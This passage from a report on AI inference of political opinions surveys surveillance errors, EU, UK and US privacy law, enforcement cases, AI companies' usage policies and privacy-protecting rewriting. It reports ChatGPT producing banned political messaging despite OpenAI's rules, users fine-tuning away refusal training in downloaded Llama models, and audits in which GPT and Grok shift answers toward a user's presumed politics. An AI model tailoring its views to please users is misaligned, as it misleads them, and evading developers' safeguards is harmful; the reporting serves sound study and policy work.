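With an error rate of 0.1%, a student's chance of being wrongly flagged is still almost 10%, or about 4,800 students out of 50,000. Errors in a real system would not be independent, because some people write about the Middle East every day and others never do. Students who often discuss the conflict, including those who condemn Hamas, would face most of the false alarms.

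### Self-censorship

People who expect the government to read their posts may stop writing them. Axios reported that student visa holders were starting to avoid protests critical of Israel, but it gave no figures and attributed the change to President Trump's executive orders as a whole. Axios broke the news of "Catch and Revoke" in the same article, so the students were probably reacting to earlier measures. One was a January 2025 fact sheet in which the White House warned foreigners who had joined "pro-jihadist protests": "We will find you, and we will deport you." Such a direct threat could keep people away from protests even if the government used no software.

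In the smartphone experiment, Radway and colleagues measured a different kind of caution. They asked participants how comfortable they would be giving a social media app access to their data, both before and after they saw what the models had inferred about them. Comfort fell for all four kinds of data. It fell most for photos, with a typical participant's odds of choosing a higher comfort level dropping by about two thirds. Of all participants, 52% said they would handle such requests differently in future, and 28% said they wouldn't.

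This shows that seeing an inference about oneself can change attitudes quickly. But participants only said what they would do, some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and there was no comparison group that used the app without seeing inferences. Staying silent about a war or an election may also be a much greater sacrifice than refusing an app access to photos, so the 52% can't be used to estimate how many people would censor themselves under surveillance.

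The participants were comfortable with accurate statements 66% of the time, but with extremely inaccurate ones only 27% of the time. One person whose income the app had overestimated worried that the tax authorities might reach the same conclusion. If people feel the same about political labels, an unreliable tool could silence more of them than a reliable one. Someone who opposes a banned movement has little to fear from a tool that never makes mistakes, but good reason to avoid the subject if the tool often confuses critics with supporters.

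Someone who believes that the government searches for keywords can avoid a few words and keep talking about everything else. Inference from ordinary conversation is harder to avoid, because people can't know which of their posts a model will use to predict their politics. To hide their views, they might have to stop posting about religion, health and electric cars as well.

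## What does the law say about inferred political opinions?

European Union law limits what others may do with people's posts, even when anyone can read them. The main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 to companies, political parties and most public bodies. Police work comes under a separate directive, and national security lies outside EU law, so people have weaker rights against a security agency than against a political campaign.

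Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests or likely behaviour. A party that runs a model over Ruth's posts to predict whether she would support a limit on rent increases is profiling her. Profiling can be legal, but the party needs a legal basis for it and normally has to tell her about it within a month.

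Political opinions get extra protection. Article 9 prohibits the processing of personal data "revealing" them, as it does for religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other subjects, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Lawyers call this special category data. Four of the exceptions could matter to a campaign:

- The person has given explicit consent.
- A non-profit body with a political aim, such as a party, uses data about its members, its former members or people in regular contact with it.
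- The person has "manifestly made public" the data.
- EU or national law permits the processing because of a substantial public interest.

The GDPR's preamble expressly allows member states to let political parties compile data on people's political opinions for elections, provided there are safeguards, so the rules for parties differ from one state to another.

People can also object to profiling under Article 21 of the GDPR. *Beyond Simplification*, a position paper by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, explains that an organisation relying on its "legitimate interests" must then stop profiling the person, unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's rights. If the profiling is for direct marketing, the organisation must stop whatever its reasons.

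Article 22 restricts decisions made entirely by computer that affect someone legally or in a similarly serious way. Losing a job offer has such an effect, but receiving a leaflet about rent rarely does. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score can be such a decision if someone else relies heavily on the score. A company that sold political scores to employers could therefore be responsible when employers rely heavily on those scores to reject applicants.

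### When a guess counts as sensitive data

Ruth has never named a party, so whether Article 9 protects her depends on what "revealing" means. If it covered only explicit statements, a company could infer her politics from her truck and her church without processing special category data.

The Court of Justice rejected that narrow reading in 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published such declarations online. Readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from the partner's name. The court held that data that let someone deduce a sensitive fact have the same protection as data that state it.

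The EU Court of Justice went further in 2023, in case C-252/21, a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority. Meta had collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps, some of which related to subjects such as politics or health. The court held that Article 9 applies if such data allow a sensitive fact to be revealed, whether or not Meta was looking for that fact. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole batch even if only one item is sensitive.

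Taken literally, this covers a lot of ordinary text, because even a conversation about cars can hint at a person's politics. A garage with a list of truck owners could in theory infer something about how they vote. The court hasn't said how weak a clue can be before Article 9 stops applying. But a party that instructs a model to label people Republican or Democratic has made the inference and stored it, so it would struggle to argue that the data don't reveal political opinions.

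From 2017, for example, Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, estimated how close people were to the country's political parties without using social media or a language model. An algorithm sorted addresses into target groups using social and demographic data, and the company sold the results to organisations for targeted advertising. One man discovered that the company had labelled him as having a high affinity for a particular party. He had never agreed to this, and he found the association insulting.

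Estimates from such data are crude, but Austrian courts treated them as special category data, and the man won an order to stop further processing. He also asked for €1,000 for his distress, although the company had never shared his label with anyone.

In May 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-300/21 that breaking the GDPR doesn't automatically entitle anyone to compensation. The person must show actual damage and a causal link, but the damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. Upset and a feeling of exposure can therefore count if the person can prove them, and the court left it to the Austrian courts to decide whether the claimant had done so. The ruling allows small claims, but few people will go to court for a small sum.

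In another case about the same company, the court held that people are entitled to know exactly who has received their data, not just what kinds of organisation have received it. Someone who suspects that a broker has sold a political label about them can use this right to find out which parties bought it.

### Does a wrong guess count?

In the Meta case, the Court of Justice stated that the prohibition on processing data that reveals political opinions applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) takes the same position, covering anyone who categorises people by political belief "regardless of whether that categorisation is true". It adds that the name of the category doesn't matter, so a party that groups voters by political belief is still covered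 if it calls the group "housing segment B".

There are good reasons for this rule. If wrong guesses were exempt, a company would gain legal protection by using a worse model. Ruth would also have to disclose her real opinions to prove that the guess about her was right, which would defeat the purpose of protecting them. The harm often doesn't depend on accuracy, as the Austrian claimant's reaction suggests.

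The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to correction. This remedy is awkward for political labels, because correcting a false label reveals the person's actual views to the company. Asking the company to delete the label makes more sense.

### Online political advertising

The advertising regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025 and is stricter than the GDPR. Under Article 18 of the regulation, anyone who uses personal data to decide who sees an online political advertisement must meet all of these conditions:

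- The data came from the person concerned, so buying them from a broker is out.
- The person gave explicit consent to their use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The targeting involves no profiling that uses special category data.

Consent can't override the ban on profiling, because the regulation removes all of the GDPR's exceptions for this purpose. National governments had wanted to allow targeting with sensitive data if people explicitly agreed to it, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law's history, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Under the final text, a campaign also can't avoid asking for consent on the grounds that someone's data were already public.

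Advertisers must publish their policy on targeting, assess its risks every year and tell recipients whether they used AI to choose them. They may not target anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age. Breaking the targeting rules can lead to the GDPR's highest fines, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Parties can still send newsletters to members and subscribers without meeting the conditions in Article 18, but only if they don't use personal data to select who gets which message. For example, a party that emails all its subscribers about rent is exempt, but it loses the exemption if it uses a model to pick the subscribers who will like the email.

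Article 18 covers only online advertising, so it doesn't apply to letters or visits from canvassers, although the GDPR still does. It also doesn't affect advertisements placed next to articles about housing, because these need no personal data. In *What the Political Advertising Regulation Can Do for Researchers (and Vice Versa)*, van Drunen lists further exceptions, including opinions that people express in a personal capacity and platforms that let users upload content for free. A social network can therefore still predict which users will enjoy a party's unpaid post and show it to them, subject to the GDPR and the EU's rules for platforms.

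Van Drunen also points out that nobody has a strong duty to check what advertisers disclose. Advertisers must declare truthfully whether an advertisement is political, but the companies that publish it have to correct most information only if it is "manifestly erroneous", so a plausible lie may go unnoticed.

The two largest sellers of online advertising responded by withdrawing political advertisements from the EU. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying them before the regulation applied, and Meta announced the same in July 2025, including advertisements about social issues. Both complained that the rules were too broad or too uncertain to work with. The definition of political advertising is indeed broad, since it covers any message designed to influence a vote or a law, and van Drunen notes that the long list of factors for borderline cases gives little guidance.

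As a result, a party in the EU can't buy even an untargeted political advertisement on Facebook. The law didn't require this. People worried about microtargeting may welcome it, but it probably hurts small parties more than large ones with big email lists and well-known politicians. It also moves campaigning towards unpaid posts, where a platform uses its own predictions to decide who sees what.

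### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some systems that infer political opinions, but only those that use biometric data, meaning technical data about a person's body or physical behaviour, such as their face or the way they walk. The European Commission's guidance gives the example of a system that guesses users' politics from their photos to send them political messages. A system that does the same from the text of their posts falls outside the ban, because the meaning of a sentence isn't a physical characteristic. Typing rhythm might count as one, but a forum post doesn't record it.

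It is hard to justify treating text and faces differently based on the size of the risk, because what people write is usually better evidence of their opinions than their faces are. The stronger argument is that people can choose what they post but not what their face looks like, although few consider what a model could infer from their posts.

The act may still apply to campaigns through its list of high-risk uses, which includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, and so would cover a chatbot that argues with voters. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The list leaves out tools whose output voters never see directly, such as campaign-organising software that plans canvassing routes. A model that picks who receives a message is harder to classify, because Ruth never sees her score but gets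 a message because of it.

Developers can normally avoid most of the duties by arguing that a system on the list poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent changes, reports that developers who make this argument must still register their systems in an EU database, a requirement the Commission had tried to abolish.

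None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that member states gave final approval to a postponement in June 2026. The duties will now apply to uses on this list from 2 December 2027, so they will not cover any national election before then.

### The attempt to loosen the GDPR

The postponement was half of the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU rules on data and AI. The other half, which would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation.

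The most important change for inferred political opinions was in a leaked draft, which would have limited special category data to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. A post saying "I vote Green" would have kept its special status, but a political prediction based on posts about trucks and churches would have lost it, and much of what the court decided in 2022 and 2023 would have become irrelevant. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* calls this the most controversial proposal in the leak. The Commission dropped it. The title of Brandstätter (2025), *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*, indicates that the official version kept the existing definition.

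It did include a new exception, Article 9(2)(k), for sensitive data that ends up in AI systems. Developers who train models on billions of web pages inevitably collect some people's political opinions, and removing all of those opinions is nearly impossible. The exception would let developers keep such data if removing it would take disproportionate effort.

EDRi argues that this reverses the logic of Article 9, because companies could process sensitive data whenever removing it isn't feasible, and that it would also weaken protection for inferred data. EDRi also worries about how the exception would combine with the AI Act, which now lets more organisations use sensitive data to detect bias. For example, someone who wants to check whether a hiring tool disadvantages conservatives has to find out or guess which applicants are conservative, and may then find it hard to delete the guesses.

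*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) describes the member states' text of May 2026, which narrows the exception to "incidental and residual" sensitive data. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data, and they would have to erase any they found. If they couldn't erase it, perhaps because a model had memorised it, they would have to protect it against disclosure and inference. The exception wouldn't cover data that people enter in prompts. It might therefore help a company that trained a model on Ruth's forum, but not a party that pastes her posts into the model and asks how she votes.

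The EU's data protection authorities objected most strongly to another proposal, in which the Commission wanted the definition of personal data to depend on whether the particular organisation holding the data could identify someone. A data company that collects forum posts under usernames and can't tell who wrote them might then be free to label each username with a party and sell the list to a campaign that can match usernames to names. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, as warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

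The member states largely sided with the authorities. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the new definition was gone from the governments' compromise by March. The position they adopted on 21 October keeps the existing definition. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position. The position would let companies train AI on personal data if they have a legitimate interest, with a right to object.

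Article 9 still applies as before, because no change can become law until the European Parliament agrees on its position and negotiates with the governments. Rudl reported in October that Parliament was expected to decide in February 2027, but that date now looks doubtful. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy alone. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's talks had stopped because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was split.

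### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 9, after leaving the EU, but the Data Protection Act 2018 lets registered political parties process data revealing people's political opinions without their consent if this is necessary for the party's political activities, which include campaigning, fundraising and surveys. A party must not do this if it is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress, and it must stop processing a person's data if that person asks in writing. The tenants' group from the earlier examples couldn't rely on this rule because it isn't a registered party.

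The processing must still be "necessary", so a party would have to explain why it needed to read years of posts when it could knock on doors. It would also have to tell people what it was doing. It needs consent before sending campaign emails, texts or private messages to individuals, because the ICO treats these as direct marketing. Britain has no equivalent of the EU's ban on profiling for online political advertisements.

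The United States has no general federal privacy law. About 20 states have passed their own, and most give extra protection to listed types of sensitive data. The lists in Virginia, Colorado, Connecticut and California include religious beliefs and sexual orientation, but not political opinions. California also lists "philosophical beliefs", which might cover some political convictions. States may have left out political opinions partly because party registration is already a public record in many of them.

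Some of these laws deal with inference explicitly. Colorado's rules cover sensitive traits that a company infers, such as religion, so the omission of politics isn't due to a failure to consider inference. California counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people may ask to see them, even when the business drew them from public sources. A Californian could use this right against a data company that sells political scores, but not against a campaign, because the law covers only for-profit businesses.

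The First Amendment, which protects free speech, would constrain lawmakers who wanted to go further. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing. It reasoned that creating and sharing information is speech, and that Vermont had restricted it for some speakers and purposes but not others. A law against using predictions to target political messages would single out the kind of speech that American courts protect most. Rules that apply to everyone are more likely to survive a challenge. In 2020, the court left in place a ban on most automated calls to mobile phones, despite a challenge from political consultants.

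American law is stricter with the federal government in one respect, because the Privacy Act of 1974 forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. The act makes exceptions when a statute or the person authorises the record, or when it is relevant to authorised law enforcement. A file of predicted political opinions might well count as such a record. But the act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it does not cover the visa holders whose posts the State Department reviews.

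### One campaign under three legal systems

In this example, a party collects public forum posts, uses a model to predict who would support a limit on rent increases, and contacts those people. Ruth is one of them. We first assume that she lives in an EU country.

Her posts are personal data even if she writes under a username, because the party intends to work out who she is. The prediction is profiling. It also concerns a political opinion, because the party wants to know whether she agrees with a policy it is campaigning on. Under the court's reasoning, it doesn't matter whether the model is right. The party therefore needs an exception from Article 9.

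Ruth hasn't consented and isn't a party member, so the party's best argument is that she made her posts public. But she published complaints about her landlord, and the party used them to infer something she hadn't published, her view of a law. In a 2024 case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the Court of Justice held that speaking publicly about one's sexual orientation doesn't allow a social network to use other data about it for advertising. By the same logic, a post about rent probably doesn't allow the party to predict everything else Ruth believes. If she had written "I support rent limits", the party would be in a stronger position under the GDPR, but it would have little need for a model to infer her view.

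National law is the remaining option and may give parties some leeway, but it can't make this online advertising lawful. The advertising regulation prohibits the campaign because the party took the data from a forum, has no separate consent and profiled people by political opinion.

| | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting Ruth's opinion from public posts | Prohibited unless an exception applies | A registered party may, if necessary for its political activities | Generally legal |
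| Using the prediction to show her an online advertisement | Prohibited, even with consent | Same rule as for the prediction | Generally legal |
| Using it to send her a letter | Depends on the GDPR and national law | Same rule as for the prediction | Generally legal |
| Using it to email or text her | As for advertisements, and often needs separate consent | Needs consent | Legal, with limits on automated texts |
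| How she can stop it | Object, or complain to the data protection authority | Write to the party, or complain to the ICO | Opt out of messages, but rarely of the profiling |

A party in the EU could legally do something similar by asking people. It could invite visitors to its website to choose the subjects they want to read about, then send everyone the same newsletter with a section on each. Ruth would read the section about rent. Tailoring added little in the experiments, so the party might lose very few votes this way.

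### Enforcement

Regulators have punished political profiling several times, but seldom quickly. In 2019 the Austrian data protection authority fined Österreichische Post €18 million over its estimates of people's party affinities and other breaches. A court annulled the fine a year later because the authority hadn't identified an individual whose conduct it could attribute to the company. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a German case that authorities don't have to identify such a person, which undercuts the reason for the annulment.

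The closest case to targeting messages at people who are likely to agree with them involved the European Commission. In 2023 the Commission ran advertisements on X to build support for a proposed law on detecting child abuse material. It used keywords, such as the names of politicians and parties, to exclude users whose interests suggested that they were Eurosceptic or nationalist. After a complaint from noyb, the European Data Protection Supervisor found in December 2024 that the Commission had unlawfully processed data on political opinions. It reprimanded the Commission but did not fine it.

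In Britain, the ICO found that the Conservative Party had bought estimates of the ethnic origin and religion of about 10 million voters, based on their names. The head of the ICO told MPs in 2021 that the party had lacked a legal basis for this and had deleted the estimates. The ICO didn't fine the party for the estimates, but that year it fined the party £10,000 for sending marketing emails to 51 people who hadn't agreed to receive them.

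American regulators usually have to rely on general rules against unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission applied these rules to inferences when it accused the location-data company Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling sensitive characteristics derived from people's movements, including their political activities. But the commission has little power over political campaigns themselves.

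### Too strict or too weak?

Barczentewicz thinks European regulators interpret the GDPR so broadly that it has become a "law of everything", and that the reform will make them more powerful. The governments' text moves many unsettled questions out of the law and into guidance from the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities work together. Courts generally can't review this guidance because it isn't formally binding. EDRi instead fears that companies will decide for themselves what effort is proportionate and that individuals won't be able to challenge them. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found the same division over the wider package, with industry calling the reform too slow and digital-rights groups saying it goes too far.

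Barczentewicz reasonably argues that a rule covering everything from which someone could deduce a political opinion is impossible to follow consistently, so authorities end up choosing whom to pursue. They could reduce the problem by concentrating on organisations that make such deductions or treat people differently because of them. This would still cover Österreichische Post, but not the garage that keeps a list of truck owners.

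The rules on advertising look weak for a different reason, because campaigns can use substitutes for the data they aren't allowed to use. Van Drunen describes an investigation by the Belgian newspaper *De Tijd* into the 2024 European elections, before the new targeting rules applied. The far-right party Vlaams Belang had systematically excluded people interested in African countries or Turkish football clubs from the audience for its advertisements, so these interests served as a substitute for ethnicity. The regulation now covers such substitutes in principle, however they are labelled, but somebody has to notice them. In this case journalists and researchers did, using data that the platform had to publish.

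Enforcement can also come too late. Under the regulation, violations in the last month before an election count as particularly serious, and authorities should act quickly. But the reprimand over the Commission's 2023 advertisements came more than a year after they ran. A party that wins an election with an illegal campaign keeps its seats while the authority investigates.

Van Drunen observes that the EU had to regulate targeted political advertising before it had the data to understand the problem. The experiments since then suggest that lawmakers overestimated how much personal data adds to persuasion. A ban that even consent can't lift would be hard to justify if manipulation were the only concern, but privacy is a separate reason for it that doesn't depend on whether targeting works. The Austrian who sued the postal company objected to it guessing his politics and keeping the guess on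 file, and didn't claim that an advertisement had changed his mind.

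## What can AI companies and individuals do about it?

A regulator may need more than a year to act against an illegal campaign, but an AI company can close the campaign's account the same day. It can also train its models to refuse such work. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, notes that many developers train their models partly to produce fewer outputs that break the company's rules. These measures protect Ruth only if the company's rules prohibit what someone wants to do with her posts and that person needs the company's model to do it.

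### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's rules are the most specific. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which includes "inferring sensitive attributes". They don't define these attributes, but they probably include political opinions.

They also prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. According to OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, nobody may use its services to write campaign messages at scale, run a public campaign chatbot or decide which voter should get which message, even if a human checks every message first. A campaign may still use ChatGPT to summarise polls, look for trends in its data or draft a speech. For example, it could use ChatGPT to find out that rent worries many people in Ruth's district, but not to decide whether Ruth should get the leaflet about rent.

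Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has loosened its rules on politics. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower bans on deception and on "voter and campaign targeting". Users had complained that the old rule hindered policy research and political writing. The current *Usage Policy*, which the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, does not mention voter targeting. It mentions inferring political opinions only in a rule about biometric data, similar to one in the EU's AI Act.

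Profiling Ruth with Claude could still break other rules. Anthropic bans targeting or tracking people without their consent by monitoring their online activities, including through data collected earlier. Read strictly, this covers a party that runs Claude over Ruth's old posts, though a lenient reader would say that predicting her view of rent limits isn't tracking. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* more clearly bars agents from building profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics, but the available version is older than the November policy. Writing campaign material is acceptable in itself. When Anthropic tested Claude on 600 election-related prompts in April 2026, it counted creating campaign content among the legitimate requests.

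Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but has no rule on campaigning or political profiling. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids inferring private or sensitive information about people unless the user has a legal right to do so. This adds a contractual ban to an existing legal one in the EU, but may add nothing in the United States, where predicting someone's political views from public posts is generally legal.

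All four companies allow exceptions, which matter most when the customer is a government. OpenAI requires customers to get its approval for police, intelligence and national-security work, and says even approved customers may not use its tools for mass domestic surveillance. The word "domestic" makes it unclear whether this rule would protect a student applying for a visa from abroad. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with some government customers, and Meta considers requests from government agencies case by case. Google allows exceptions where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harms.

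### Candidates who pay for ChatGPT

The Washington Post reported in September 2026, based on campaign finance filings, that 39 candidates for the US Congress had paid for OpenAI subscriptions during the election cycle. About 30 parties and political action committees had also paid OpenAI, and the Republican National Committee had spent the most, roughly $9,700 (quoted in Slashdot, *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters*, 2026).

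Buying a ChatGPT subscription doesn't break OpenAI's rules. Two of the 39 candidates stated in their filings that they had used ChatGPT for advertising, which OpenAI prohibits. The other 37 may have used it to write internal memos or summarise polls, which OpenAI permits. The filings don't show that anyone used ChatGPT to infer individual voters' opinions. But they probably miss many users, as political consultants told the Post, because a volunteer with a personal account wouldn't necessarily be listed.

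The Post's own tests are better evidence of how OpenAI enforces its rules. In July and August, its reporters asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. It refused the same request about a month later. ChatGPT also wrote an email asking for donations to a particular candidate, then refused the same request later that day. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes an earlier Post investigation, from 2023, in which ChatGPT wrote a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Trump.

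These requests mentioned a candidate or a cause, but a request to infer someone's opinions may not. It can look innocent, since a forum moderator or a novelist might also ask what the writer of some posts cares about. A campaign could have ChatGPT summarise each person's posts, then match people to leaflets in a spreadsheet that OpenAI can't see. In the 2025 experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, GPT-4o and o3 did not refuse when asked to infer people's politics from their usernames.

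Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told the Post that OpenAI's rules can seem arbitrary, because a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop a childcare policy but not to write a social media post promoting it. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI, and restricting mass messages and campaign chatbots makes sense for that purpose. In the large UK experiments, talking with a model changed people's opinions far more than giving the model personal information about them did, so OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots probably limits persuasion more than its ban on choosing recipients.

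### Models that run on a laptop

OpenAI catches some prohibited uses. Its report *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes banning accounts, some apparently linked to Chinese government entities, that had used ChatGPT to help plan surveillance, profile people and research critics. But people who lose an account can often continue with another model. In January 2024, OpenAI cut off a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating presidential candidate Dean Phillips for an outside group that supported him. The group reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

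Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, which can be compressed to about 4 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop. Someone who runs the model there needs no account, and Meta cannot read the prompts or switch the model off. The downloaded copy keeps any training to refuse requests, but the user can weaken that training by fine-tuning the model. The model is also capable enough to predict political views. When Lee and colleagues tested it on Reddit users' everyday writing, with political texts filtered out, it scored slightly higher than GPT-4o.

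Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* still legally requires users to follow Meta's acceptable use policy, so users who break the policy also breach a contract. To enforce it, however, Meta would first have to find out what those users were doing on their own computers.

### Assistants that adapt to their users' politics

People also reveal their politics to AI assistants, and some assistants change their answers in response. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested this in September in 7,500 conversations with six systems. The scripted users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed in small talk. They then asked a question, pressed twice for a direct answer and had the assistant guess their ideology on a scale from 0 to 10.

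On abortion, four of the systems behaved very differently:

| System | Response to questions about abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Answered everyone and moved towards each user's view |
| Gemma (Google) | Took no position with anyone |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, without adopting their view |
| Grok (xAI) | Moved towards conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers |

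All six models adapted to the user when the subject was pineapple on pizza, so Timoneda concludes that their restraint on abortion reflects a policy rather than a lack of ability. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six held the same position with every user, while Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most.

In the abortion conversations, the scripted users also asked about gun control, on which they had expressed no opinion, and Grok adapted its answers to them there too. A conservative who favours stricter gun laws would therefore get an answer meant for a typical conservative. Peng and colleagues found the same kind of stereotyping in digital twins.

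Developers' own tests can miss such differences. OpenAI varies the slant of about 500 questions, and Anthropic asks Claude to argue opposite sides of an issue, but neither varies who is asking. Companies could fill this gap by running Timoneda's test before each release. Repeating it matters because Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. However, the scripted users revealed their side shortly before asking, so the results may not apply to people whose views an assistant has to infer from months of scattered remarks. The experiment also didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

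Giving a model personal information about a user can make it more or less agreeable, depending on the task. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with profiles of invented users' demographics and personality. With these profiles, the models became more open to the user's position in debates, but challenged the user's assumptions more often when giving personal advice. The profiles contained no political views, so the study can't show whether models would become more open to a user's position or challenge it more when asked for advice on how to vote.

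### Chats as advertising data

An assistant's guesses about a user could also be useful to advertisers. LeoDex's *OpenAI bans political ads as ChatGPT begins ad testing in US* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing ads in February with American users on the free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) confirms that political ads remain banned, so a candidate can't pay to appear next to Ruth's question about a rent increase.

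The ban leaves open what other advertisers may learn from Ruth's chats. OpenAI says it considers a conversation's content and context when deciding whether an advertisement is suitable, and that it shows none in certain conversations about hardship or other sensitive situations. These safeguards affect where advertisements appear, but not whether a political leaning ChatGPT inferred in March could affect which products Ruth sees in June. To rule that out, a company would have to promise separately not to use stored facts and inferences this way.

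Meta promises not to use prompts and answers from its Llama API, a service for software developers, to personalise advertising. The promise doesn't cover conversations with its consumer assistant, Meta AI.

### Rewriting a text to hide an opinion

People can try to make their writing less revealing before they post it. Removing names does little to hide their politics, which are inferred from what they write about and how. Suppose Ruth writes: "Second rent increase this year from Brightwater Homes. The city should have stopped them months ago." Replacing the landlord's name with "my landlord" makes her slightly harder to identify but leaves her opinion obvious.

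A language model can help with the rest, in a loop:

1. One model, acting as the attacker, reads the text, guesses the writer's view and lists the phrases that gave it away.
2. A second model rewrites those phrases and keeps everything else as close to the original as it can.
3. The attacker tries again on the new text.
4. The loop ends when the attacker does no better than chance, or when further changes would damage the text too much.

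In Ruth's case, the attacker would flag the sentence about the city, and the second model might replace it with "I wasn't expecting another one." That would make the attacker's guess less certain, but it would also remove Ruth's complaint about the city. Removing a political opinion may remove the whole point of a message, while hiding someone's age or home town often leaves the point intact.

Any test of such a system therefore has to measure both how far the attacker's accuracy falls and how much of the meaning survives, since a system could defeat any attacker by deleting the text. Accuracy has to be compared with chance. If rewriting lowers it from 80% to 60% on a two-party question, the attacker has lost two thirds of its advantage over a coin toss. To measure meaning, readers can rate how well the new version conveys the original.

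The filtering test by Lee and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well a cruder method works for politics. Removing every text flagged as political, along with everything it said, reduced GPT-4o's advantage over guessing by about a quarter on Reddit and only about 8% on Debate.org. Rewriting whatever the attacker finds most revealing might work better, since GPT-4o relied on so few texts per Reddit user. But the attacker will then turn to the next most revealing texts, and the experiment didn't test rewriting, so it doesn't show how much those would reveal.

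Text that hides Ruth's politics from one attacker's model may not hide them from a newer model, which may detect clues the first one missed. It is also safer to make the model's prediction uncertain than to push it towards the wrong party, because a false label can harm Ruth too.

The rewriting tool can itself be a privacy risk. If Ruth sends her drafts to an online service, its owner sees what she wanted to hide. She can avoid this by downloading models and running both the attacker and the rewriter on her own laptop.

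Rewriting new posts does little to protect the years of text people may have already posted. They can edit or delete old posts where the site allows it, but others may have copied them. Debate.org has closed, but Lee and colleagues could still analyse its users' old debates with models that didn't exist when those users decided what was safe to say.

### Which inferences users accept

Most people don't know what a model could infer about them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that shows them. It reads a person's exported ChatGPT history, extracts facts, draws conclusions from them and links each conclusion to the messages behind it. In one example, the tool infers from a request for help with a sick-leave note, with 78% confidence, that the user may feel pressure to work while ill.

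In May 2026, the researchers reported how 18 regular ChatGPT users reacted to 215 such inferences from their own histories. On average, participants were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some inferences bothered them because they were wrong or distorted, others because they were accurate but intrusive. Participants in the smartphone study by Radway and colleagues also disliked inaccurate statements, more than any other kind.

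The participants were generally comfortable with the company behind the assistant making and using inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps receiving them. Even those who said they cared a lot about privacy felt this way. The participants were 18 regular ChatGPT users who agreed to have their histories analysed, so they were probably more relaxed about such inferences than most people. The tool also sorted inferences into broad categories, such as identity, interests and goals, so the findings don't show how people feel about political inferences specifically.

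Some participants wanted to correct or delete wrong inferences, while others didn't mind accurate ones as long as they could decide who else used them. Current assistants often let people delete stored memories, but if Ruth deletes the fact that she rents her home, the assistant can work it out again the next time she mentions her landlord. A setting that keeps political inferences away from advertisers and other apps would protect her better, and she could use it without telling the company whether its guess about her politics was right.

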